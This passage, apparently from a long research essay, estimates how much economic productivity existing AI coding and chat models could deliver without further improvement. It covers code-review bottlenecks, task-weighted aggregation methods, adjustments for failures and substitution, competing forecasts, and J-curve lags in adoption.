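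Developers don't seem to have split their work into more pieces, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, although some of the fixes may have repaired faults that agents introduced.

The reviewers had trouble keeping up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having people review less.

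| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that still got a commented human review were not merged faster. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to merge in 2026, compared with at least 63 hours before the increase. After adjusting for author, month and size, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

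The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure would not detect working code that nobody will understand in two years. If the company has put off some of the review work, its real gain is smaller than the count of pull requests suggests.

A doubling is also more than the web shop could achieve even with instant coding. This could still be consistent with Amdahl's law, because the agents may also have sped up debugging and testing, developers may have moved hours from other work into coding, and the company reduced human review. A count of pull requests doesn't show how much each change contributed, and it leaves out any design work or mentoring that suffered.

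AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three major model releases, which is the most relevant result for a frozen model. That might suggest the gains came from more use of the tools rather than better models, but only 36 developers worked without AI after the last release, so the comparison is imprecise. The gain also tracked how much people used AI more closely than how many months they had used it, but productive developers naturally produce more AI-written code. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, increases that a strict halt would rule out.

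Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A firm whose programmers mostly maintain a 15-year-old system therefore has little reason to expect its output to double.

### Eight times the lines and 30% more releases

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is larger still, but it is measured in lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

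Lines of code are a poor measure of output because models may use more of them for the same result. Kwa estimates from METR's first trial that developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per change when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 gives about 4.4. Researchers also do more than code. If coding takes up half of their time and nothing else gets faster, then in a standard economic model total output grows by the square root of the growth in code output. That is 2.8 times for the raw figure and 2.1 times for the corrected one.

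The extra lines of code may also be less useful. If every finished project needed code and other work in the same proportions, and coding took up half of staff time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means Anthropic's staff now write much more code for each unit of other work. Some of that code may replace slower ways of getting results, and some probably went into Cadillac tasks, such as Kwa's example from METR of building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

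Measured gains are smaller for outputs closer to the customer. Demirer and colleagues estimated how adopting autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone) affected each stage of production on GitHub.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
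| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with more human effort. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. Even with unlimited code and fixed human effort, output at the next stage could only rise by a factor of

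(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when it receives 1% more code. If θ were one half, the limit would be 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. This is pessimistic, because developers would move some of the hours they save into the later stages, as Amdahl's law assumes.

The release count may also understate the gain, because a team that releases monthly will still make 12 releases a year however much each one contains. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of benefit after release either. New apps became more common in three of four large marketplaces, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. These data mostly exclude business and internal software, where much of the value could lie.

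### Changing the work around a frozen model

Removing these obstacles doesn't require a better model. A team can specify jobs more clearly, rely more on automated tests, have AI review the code, keep changes small, and stop requiring human approval for every change. The evidence that these steps work is uneven, though each is easy to argue for.

A clear specification should reduce review work, because the reviewer can check a change against agreed requirements instead of working out what it was meant to do. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company where an engineer has Claude Code start each significant change from a short specification and a test that fails until the change works. Five developers made 1,019 commits in four months, and the company released new versions to customers on most business days. A small team can therefore work this way at a good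 pace, but without a comparison team, it is unclear how much the specifications contributed to that pace. The project also began with about 241,000 lines of code that an agent had written elsewhere, and many of the faults in that code appeared only in real use.

How much automated tests help depends largely on who writes them. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that review was quicker in projects that ran automatic checks, and that changes that went through longer checks were more likely to be merged. But AI-written changes that included test code had about half the odds of being merged. Reviewers may distrust tests written by the same agent as the code, or these changes may be more complicated. If distrust is the reason, the shop could have a person write the important tests, or at least approve them before the agent starts.

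AI review is already common, but on its own it doesn't seem to relieve reviewers much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with pull requests. Teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try it, which would hide a benefit. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites other studies in which AI reviewers added comments without shortening the wait, even where they reduced manual effort.

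Anthropic estimates that automated AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. The estimate comes from a retrospective test by the company that sells the reviewer, and it doesn't count false alarms. Because the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, the result supports adding AI review to human review more than replacing human review with it. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company despite the automated reviewer.

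Smaller changes are easier to check, but agents are leading teams to submit larger ones. Pull requests got longer at the company He and colleagues studied. At Meta, the number of lines in each human-submitted change roughly doubled in a year, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). A scaffold could easily cap each submission at, say, 200 lines. No documented case from 2026 isolates the effect of such a limit, and splitting one change into five would give reviewers five descriptions to read.

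Changing the approval rules has produced the most impressive results. Meta built a system called RADAR that scores the risk of each code change, runs automatic checks and an AI review, and merges the change without waiting for a person if it passes. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Its median review took 35% less time than the median human review, and Meta reports no loss of safety during the gradual rollout.

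The 35% comes from comparing low-risk changes with the rest, and simple changes would probably have gone through faster anyway. It also measures elapsed time, which includes waiting, and a change can wait two days for a review that takes ten minutes. If the web shop exempted easy changes from human review, and these made up 40% of its changes but only 10% of its reviewing hours, review would fall from 15% to 13.5% of the work. With coding three times as fast, output would rise to 1.27 times its original level instead of 1.25, though fixes would reach customers sooner.

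Few teams have gone as far as Meta. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that automation approved only 0.07% of agents' pull requests in its GitHub sample, and it recommends automatic merging for small, well-tested changes. Meanwhile, many open-source projects have become stricter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' changes merged with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human changes. Projects skipped review far more often for tests (69%) than for bug fixes (25%), so they were already informally sorting changes by risk.

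Halving review time, as in the example, therefore looks possible for some teams, but no 2026 case clearly shows it in hours of human work. Randomly assigning teams to the new rules and counting their reviewers' hours would test it directly.

### Work that nobody would have started

Amdahl's law, like a timed trial, leaves out the jobs that developers take on only because they have an agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* looks for such jobs in the programming languages developers use. A Python programmer who has never learned Swift ordinarily wouldn't build an iPhone app, but she might if an agent could write the Swift while she specified and checked the result.

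The study followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months and dated each one's adoption of Claude Code from the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author. In the month they adopted it, developers used 2.5 more languages than those who had not yet done so, up from an average of 0.9, and 1.2 of these were languages they had not previously used in the data. Among equally active developers, those who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as those who had worked in many. This difference fits the idea that agents remove a barrier, and a general burst of enthusiasm wouldn't explain it.

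A developer may also install Claude Code because she has decided to build something in an unfamiliar language, in which case she would have started the project anyway, perhaps more slowly. About two thirds of the rise in languages remained when the study left out every commit that listed Claude as an author. The rise therefore wasn't just a count of the agent's own files, but the same result would be expected if new projects had prompted people to adopt the tool. For this reason, the study reports its results as associations.

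Even if agents caused the whole expansion, counting languages doesn't measure what the work is worth. Comparing how long a job takes with and without an agent can put an upper limit on the gain. Suppose a phone app for the web shop's warehouse would take 200 hours to build by hand but is worth only 60 hours of programming time to the shop, so nobody builds it. With an agent, it takes 40 hours. The shop gains the equivalent of 20 hours of programming time (60 − 40), far less than the 160-hour difference in building time.

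The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's most striking example. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were presumably worth less than that much of a person's time, though they could still have been very valuable. In a survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

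Some organisations now build software they would otherwise have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much money this saved or how well the replacements work. Purchased software has meanwhile gained share in US investment, so any switch is still too small to show up in the totals. An organisation that builds its own tool also has to maintain it, so any estimate of the savings should count the hours spent on maintenance as well as the subscription it no longer pays for.

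## From task savings to the whole economy

Computer and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*. Even if every programmer became twice as productive, national output per hour would rise by only a few per cent, so a large gain for the whole economy has to come mostly from other jobs. To estimate the total gain, economists list the tasks people do at work, estimate how much time AI saves on each, and add up the savings, weighting each task by its importance.

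### How to add up savings on different tasks

The calculation measures the saving on a task as ln(time without AI / time with AI). A task that drops from 60 minutes to 12 has a log saving of ln(5), or 1.61, and one that drops from 60 minutes to 54 has a log saving of 0.105. The log gain in labour productivity is then the sum, over all tasks, of

occupation's share of all wages × task's share of the occupation's time × log saving on the task

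Wages serve as weights because an hour of a well-paid worker's time presumably produces more.

In an invented economy, programmers earn 10% of all wages and office staff earn the other 90%. Programmers spend 23% of their time on code, and AI cuts that time by 80%, which contributes 0.10 × 0.23 × 1.61 = 0.037. Office staff spend 5% of their time on email, and AI halves it, which contributes 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.031. The total is 0.068, so output per hour rises by about 7%. The smaller time saving in office work adds almost as much as the larger one in programming because office staff earn nine times as much in total.

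A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 justifies this sum. If an activity becomes slightly cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the percentage fall in cost times the activity's share of spending. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the activities fit together. In an efficient economy, firms have already spread workers and machines so well that moving a few would not change output, so economists can ignore the reshuffling that follows a small saving. The theorem assumes competitive prices and is exact only for very small changes, so applying it to an 80% saving causes problems that come up later.

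The same calculation gives a smaller figure for total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. AI's time savings make labour more productive, but not machines or buildings. If labour accounts for 60% of costs, a 10% gain in labour productivity corresponds to a gain of about 6% in total factor productivity. The labour productivity figure is larger because the calculation assumes that firms buy more equipment as their workers become more productive.

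### Claude's estimate of its own savings

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) applied this method to the models of autumn 2025. They took 100,000 conversations from Claude's chat service and had Claude estimate, for each task, how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. They matched the conversations to O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and took wages from official statistics. Claude also estimated how people in each occupation divide their time.

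The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, which cut the time by about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that if AI use for all these tasks spread to everyone in the US over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1%. This would double US labour productivity growth, which has been about 1.8% a year since 2019.

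Over ten years, 1.8% a year compounds to a gain of about 20% (1.018¹⁰ ≈ 1.195), and 1.1% a year to about 12%. The total gain matters more than the yearly rate, because the ten years are only an assumption about the speed of adoption. If the same adoption took five years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 3.6% a year, for about the same total gain as 1.8% a year over ten.

The estimate comes close to answering the question about frozen models. Anthropic states that the estimate holds AI capabilities and people's effectiveness in using them constant for all ten years. It therefore assumes that the adoption gap closes on tasks for which somebody already uses Claude, and that the scaffold, user and workflow gaps stay the same. Software developers contribute 19% of the total gain, general and operations managers about 6%, and restaurants, construction and retail very little.

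The estimated gain of 1.8% a year for ten years is equivalent to AI making 11% of working time, weighted by wages, five times as productive and leaving the rest unchanged. The ten-year gain is 0.178 in logs, and an 80% time saving on a task is 1.61, so the affected share is 0.178 divided by 1.61, or 0.11. The 11% doesn't seem excessive, but a fivefold speedup is far larger than most trials have found.

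### Two answers for one programmer

Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI cuts that time by 80%, a programmer's output rises by a factor of 5^0.23, or about 1.45, under the log formula. If every finished job instead requires all of a programmer's tasks in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, output rises by a factor of only 1 / (0.77 + 0.23/5), or about 1.23.

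The two answers differ because they assume different uses of the time she saves. In the log formula, she still spends 23% of her week on code, writes five times as much, and gets substantial value from the extra code. In the fixed-proportions calculation, she spreads the saved hours over all her tasks and completes 23% more jobs. The gap widens as the saving grows. If AI cut her coding time by 99%, the log formula would multiply her output by 2.9, but she would have to find good uses for a hundred times as much code. With fixed proportions, no saving in coding time could multiply her output by more than 1.30.

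In its January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic recalculated the total with different assumptions about how easily one task can substitute for another. An elasticity of substitution of 1 reproduces the log formula. At 0.5, where more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another, Anthropic's way of averaging gives the programmer the same 1.23 as Amdahl's law. The gain for the whole economy falls from 1.8% a year to between 0.7% and 0.9%. At 1.5, where people can specialise in whatever AI speeds up most, the gain rises to between 2.2% and 2.6%.

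The low value is more plausible for most jobs. A teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to teach the class, and GitHub data from Demirer and colleagues imply an elasticity of only 0.25 between code and the human effort of releasing it. Substitution could become easier over several years as firms redesign jobs, but part of the gain would then come from closing the workflow gap rather than from adoption alone.

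### Taking failures into account

The January report also accounted for Claude's failures. Claude judged that it had completed the task in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of requests through the API, the interface that companies use to connect Claude to their own software. Through the API, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more.

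The API figure may be too low for a finished piece of work, because Anthropic could see only single requests and answers in the API data. In a chat, a person can point out a mistake and get a better answer, and success rates in chats fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. The chat figure may be too high for office work, because it includes personal tasks, which succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 61% for software development.

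Anthropic multiplied the log saving on each task by its success rate and added everything up again.

| Adjustment | Extra growth a year, from chats | Extra growth a year, from the API | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Failures | 1.2% | 1.0% | 10–13% |
| Tasks that substitute poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9% | 0.7% | 7–9% |
| Both | 0.8% | 0.6% | 6–8% |

The two adjustments overlap. Once the slow tasks limit the overall pace, it matters less whether AI makes the fast ones three or five times as fast.

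The adjustment for failures is probably too small. Say a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, and AI succeeds 67% of the time. Anthropic's method gives an average of about 20 minutes. But someone whose attempt fails has spent the 12 minutes and still has an hour of work to do, so the real average is 12 + 0.33 × 60, or about 32 minutes. If that average applied to every task, the log formula would give a gain of about 0.7% a year instead of 1.2%. The programmer who does her tasks in fixed proportions would gain 12% instead of 23%.

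Anthropic defends its method by assuming that a task is made up of smaller pieces and that people use AI only on the pieces it can handle. The multiplication is correct under that assumption, but people would have to know beforehand which pieces those are. Someone with long experience of one model might know this fairly well, and everyone would have time to learn it if the model stopped changing.

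Anthropic found in March that experienced users succeed 3 to 4 percentage points more often than new users, after adjusting for what they ask. Raising the overall success rate by 4 points, from 67% to 71%, would lift the yearly productivity gain from about 1.2% to 1.3%. Experienced users also bring more valuable tasks, which this calculation leaves out.

### Time spent outside the chat

Claude can estimate how long a conversation took, but it can't observe the user checking a figure afterwards, rewriting a paragraph or starting again in a new chat the next day. Tamkin and McCrory say their estimates of time saved may therefore be too high, though they don't estimate by how much. An average task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it. Another 20 minutes of checking would reduce the time saved from 80% to 58% and nearly halve the gain for the economy.

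Tamkin and McCrory also list savings from earlier randomised trials, which include 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and some below zero. The table keeps AI's share of working time at 11% and changes only the saving.

| Average saving on those tasks | Extra growth a year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, Claude's estimate | 1.8% | 20% |
| 58%, after 20 minutes of checking | 1.0% | 10% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 6% |
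| 26% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 14% | 0.2% | 2% |

The lower rows may be too pessimistic for today's models, because the trials tested older ones. The trials also measured different outcomes, so the 26%, for example, is a rise in completed tasks rather than a cut in time. Still, the trials timed or counted real work, and model progress alone doesn't adequately explain such a large gap between their results and Claude's estimates.

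### How well an AI can judge the time it saves

When Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates by rewording the request, the correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that the estimates are consistent, not that they are accurate. A more demanding test compared Claude's estimates with the recorded working times for 1,000 software tasks. Given each task's title and description, Claude produced estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times. The correlation was 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which they made with full knowledge of the project.

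That is a respectable result, but a rank correlation only shows how well Claude can tell long tasks from short ones. The economic estimate depends on the average ratio between the time tasks take without AI and the time they take with it, and nobody checked Claude's estimates of the time with AI against measured times. In the software test, Claude tended to overestimate how long tasks take people, as did the model METR used on its staff's transcripts. Overestimating the time without AI inflates the estimated saving.

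Using logarithms slightly reduces the effect of overestimated task times on the total. If the 90-minute tasks really took 72 minutes, the saving would be 75% instead of 80% and the total would fall by about 14%. If they took only 45 minutes, the total would fall by 43%.

Selection is harder to correct. People bring Claude the instances of a task where they expect it to help, but the calculation applies their savings to every instance in the economy. An accountant who asks for help with a badly formatted ledger would save less time on each tidy one. Matching conversations to jobs adds more errors. Only 46% of the chats in the January sample were for work, and a student's request can match a task on a teacher's list. In Anthropic's June survey, managers were 23% of the users who responded, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so most of what managers do with Claude is counted under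 other occupations.

### Tasks that count as zero

Other errors make the estimate too low. Tamkin and McCrory assumed no saving on tasks that didn't appear in their sample, even though AI surely helps some people with some of them. The estimate is extremely sensitive to this assumption.

The January report used a million conversations instead of 100,000 and so included many more rare tasks. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, and again estimated a gain of 1.8% a year. According to a footnote, Anthropic chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier result, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would raise the gain to about 5% a year, or 63% over ten years instead of 20%.

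Fifteen conversations in a million show that a few people have tried AI on a task, not that everyone who does the task could save most of their time, so 5% is surely too high. But assuming zero savings on the same tasks is too low, and any cutoff would be arbitrary. A better method would estimate the share of each task's instances that AI could help with. Anthropic took a step in that direction by measuring how much of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully. Data entry workers score high although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two takes up most of their day. Microbiologists score low because Claude can't do their laboratory work.

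The calculation also leaves out reorganisation, because it keeps every job's mix of tasks fixed. Tamkin and McCrory point out that firms have historically gained most from a new technology by restructuring their operations around it. The calculation also covers only chats, and by June Anthropic reported that Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long agentic work, which chat transcripts don't fully capture. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat, but only one instruction from the user in Claude Code. For a halt in December 2026, the success rates and task list from autumn 2025 are therefore out of date, and the rates are probably too low and the list too short.

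### Why Acemoglu's figure is so much smaller

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in 2024. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% in all over ten years (0.66% in one version of his paper and 0.71% in another). Tamkin and McCrory used what they call Acemoglu's baseline approach and got a result about 15 times as large.

According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only about 5% of output. For a total productivity gain of 0.7%, costs in that 5% must fall by about 14% on average. In Tamkin and McCrory's estimate, the affected share is about 11%. Labour time in that 11% falls by 80%, which cuts its costs by about 48%, since labour is about 60% of costs.

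The share of tasks therefore explains a factor of 2.2, and the saving per task explains a factor of 3.4. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the logarithm. For a 10% saving, the percentage and the log are almost the same (0.10 and 0.105), but for an 80% saving the log is twice as large (1.61 against 0.80). Hulten's theorem is no longer a good approximation for savings that large, and the same assumption is why the programmer's gain was 45% instead of 23%.

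Most of the fifteenfold difference comes from disagreement about how much time AI saves on tasks people already use it for, which trials could settle. None of it comes from expecting better models.

AI Frontiers puts more weight on which jobs AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, whose results anyone can check, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, where success depends on context and may not show for a long time. He thinks AI will help little with the hard ones. This is a reasonable argument about a frozen model, but the 5% now looks low. By January, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in Anthropic's earlier work. Some use on a task is a weak test, as the rare tasks showed, but it would be surprising if so many occupations added up to only 5% of output.

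### Forecasts in which AI keeps improving

Most other forecasts don't hold the models fixed, so their figures aren't estimates of the overhang. They are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

| Forecast | Published gain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% in total over ten years | AI affects about 5% of output |
| OECD | About 0.5% a year | Regulation, liability and inertia slow adoption |
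| Goldman Sachs | 1.5% a year | Investment overcomes the obstacles |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 0.6–1.2% a year | Existing models, with failures |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 1.8% a year | Existing models on every observed task |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity and Anthropic's are for labour productivity. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with an 18% growth rate from a scenario by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. It calls this a 25-fold difference, which is wrong because the 0.71% is a total for ten years and the 18% is for a single year. Ten years of 18% annual growth would make the economy more than five times as large.

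Forecasts of AI's effect on growth can be low even when they allow for AI to improve. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares a world in which AI remains a tool that people supervise with one in which autonomous agents replace workers and researchers. AI adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth on average in the first world, and growth is 3.8 points a year faster in the second than in the first. This gap comes largely from Sytsma's assumption that the number of people limits growth only in the first world. Still, the comparison suggests that the effect of a halt in AI progress depends on whether the last models can already finish jobs by themselves.

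Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, provide the most useful framework, because their version of Hulten's formula separates what a halt would stop from what it wouldn't. They write the gain in total factor productivity as

labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI affects × share of instances done with AI × log saving on each

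In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by the start of 2030, people use it on 40% of the instances of those tasks, and each use cuts the task's cost by 0.45 log points. The gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

If models stopped improving, the 30% and the 0.45 would stay roughly where they were, apart from the effects of better scaffolds and more practice. The 40% could keep rising, and in this example, using AI on every suitable instance would raise the gain from 3% to 8% without a better model. The last instances where AI is adopted would probably gain less than the first. These values are assumptions about 2030 rather than measurements, but the formula would work with measured values for any date.

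In the middle scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, while total factor productivity is only 3% higher. When AI takes over a task completely, firms invest in more computing and other capital to run it, and the workers move to other tasks. Output per worker can therefore rise a lot even when each automated task gets only slightly cheaper. Tamkin and McCrory's calculation treats AI as a way to speed workers up, so it may miss part of the gain from agents that finish jobs alone. Workers don't necessarily share in that part, and wages in this scenario end up only 1.9% higher.

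In the other two scenarios, GDP is 1.6% and 32% higher by 2030. Brown (2026) reports in the Axios article *How AI might reshape the economy* that the US economy would reach $33.56 trillion by January 2030 without AI, $34.10 trillion in the modest scenario and $36.34 trillion in the middle one. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to any of the scenarios.

They also estimate how much AI would add by speeding up research, which the task calculation ignores. This would raise labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, partly because new ideas take decades to build up. By their figures, if AI permanently raised research spending by 8%, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 3% larger. They regard their productivity estimate as a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways in which research and automation reinforce each other. But the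 most important of these feedback loops, AI research that produces better AI, would not operate if models stopped improving.

### Subtracting what people already have

Like trials of work with and without AI, all these estimates include gains that people already have. The remaining gain is

(1 + potential gain) / (1 + gain so far) − 1

The Census Bureau's survey, in which savings of one or two hours were common, and Epoch AI's July survey suggest a rough range for the gain so far, though neither gives an average for the whole workforce. If a quarter of workers save an average of an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, AI saves about 0.9% of all working hours. If half of workers save an average of two hours, it saves 2.5%. Output per hour would then be between 1% and 3% higher than without AI, provided that people spend the saved time on other work.

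| Potential gain after full adoption | Remaining, if 1% has happened | Remaining, if 3% has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, no adjustments | 18% | 16% |
| 13%, failures (chats) | 12% | 9% |
| 8%, failures and poor substitution (chats) | 7% | 5% |
| 6%, failures and poor substitution (API) | 5% | 3% |

Subtracting the gains that have already happened hardly changes the total in the top row, but in the bottom row the higher estimate of those gains removes half of it. Measuring present use therefore matters much more to anyone who doubts Claude's estimate of its savings.

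The subtraction also mixes two kinds of evidence, because Claude estimated the potential gain from transcripts, while workers reported the gain so far from memory. METR's first trial showed that people can believe AI saves them time when it slows them down, so the gain so far could be smaller than workers report. But Claude's estimate could be inflated by more, in which case the table overstates the remaining gain. The potential gain is also for the models of autumn 2025, while workers in July 2026 were reporting savings from newer ones.

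Korinek and colleagues' formula can put the gain so far and the potential gain on the same scale. With the AI model fixed, the two differ only in the share of task instances people do with AI. If people already use AI on a fifth of the instances it suits, they have a fifth of the potential log gain, or more if they started with the instances that gain most. A statistics office could measure that share by asking a random sample of workers about the last task they finished, whether AI could have helped with it, whether they used it, and how long the work took, including corrections.

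National productivity statistics can't yet measure AI's effect. A gain of 1% to 3% spread over several years is only a fraction of a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide.

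## How long firms would take to realise the gain

Even if existing models could make a firm 10% more productive, the gain could take years to arrive, because the firm has to spend time and money before it benefits. Official statistics don't count much of that spending as investment, so a firm that is adopting AI well can seem to be getting less productive for a while.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

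Suppose the web shop wants all its staff to work with agents. They first have to write down procedures that exist only in their heads, tidy the product data, learn the tools and decide who approves what. Meanwhile they do less of their ordinary work. In this invented example, the gain eventually reaches 10%.

| Year | Hours spent reorganising | Gain in the other hours | Output that statistics count | Output including the reorganising |
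|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 92 | 100 |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 98 | 103 |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 105 | 107 |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls 8% in the first year and then grows 20% over the next three, although the real improvement is only 10%. The shop doesn't make up its lost output until the fourth year.

The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of the graph. They expect it with general purpose technologies, such as steam power and computers, which spread throughout the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Firms that adopt one have to build new processes and skills, which are valuable assets but rarely appear on a balance sheet. In simplified form, their formula for the error in productivity growth is

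true growth − measured growth = (q − 1) × investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here q is the value to the firm of a dollar of equipment once the accompanying training and reorganisation are in place. If q is 4, each dollar of equipment comes with $3 of uncounted assets. Suppose investment in AI is 1% of output and grows 40% a year, while the stock of AI capital grows 20%. Statistics then understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.6 percentage points a year, where 0.20 is the difference between the two growth rates.

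The error changes sign when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, which could easily happen in a halt. If AI investment fell 10% a year while the stock still grew 15%, statistics would overstate productivity growth by 0.75 points. Part of a rise in measured national productivity after a halt could therefore come from firms having stopped investing in new ways of working, and observers might mistake it for firms finally using the overhang.

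The evidence for the J-curve is stronger for computers than for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated in 2021 that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after counting the hidden assets that go with software and hardware. For AI, they first calculated that explaining the whole slowdown in US growth after 2010 would require $107 billion of hidden spending in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times the observable AI investment. They thought this plausible, though in a revised version of the paper they described AI's effects as small but growing.

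"The Productivity J-Curve" infers the value of firms' intangible assets from share prices, so investors who are too optimistic about a technology will make those assets look larger than they are. A firm that is wasting money on AI shows the same early dip in measured productivity as one that is reorganising well. The J-curve explains why a real gain might not be visible yet, but a dip is not evidence that a gain will follow.

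### What happened with electric motors

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric dynamo in a 1990 paper. His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) repeated the argument with dates. Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

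David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, continue the series to 1929.

| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

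The delay came largely from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. Many owners added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which saved little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order of the work, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the rest. But replacing an old plant that still worked was rarely profitable.

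Electricity wasn't the only cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, which changed how firms hired and used workers. David and Wright attribute the size of the boom to the combination of electrification and these changes in the labour market.

An office can start using AI without a new building, so there is good reason to expect it to move faster than a factory did. However, an approval procedure doesn't wear out and need replacing as a factory does, so it can last for decades without anyone asking whether it still makes sense.

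### How many firms use AI in late 2026

The main official source is the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share of firms using AI in any business function rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It was 25.0% on 1 November, after a change in the question.

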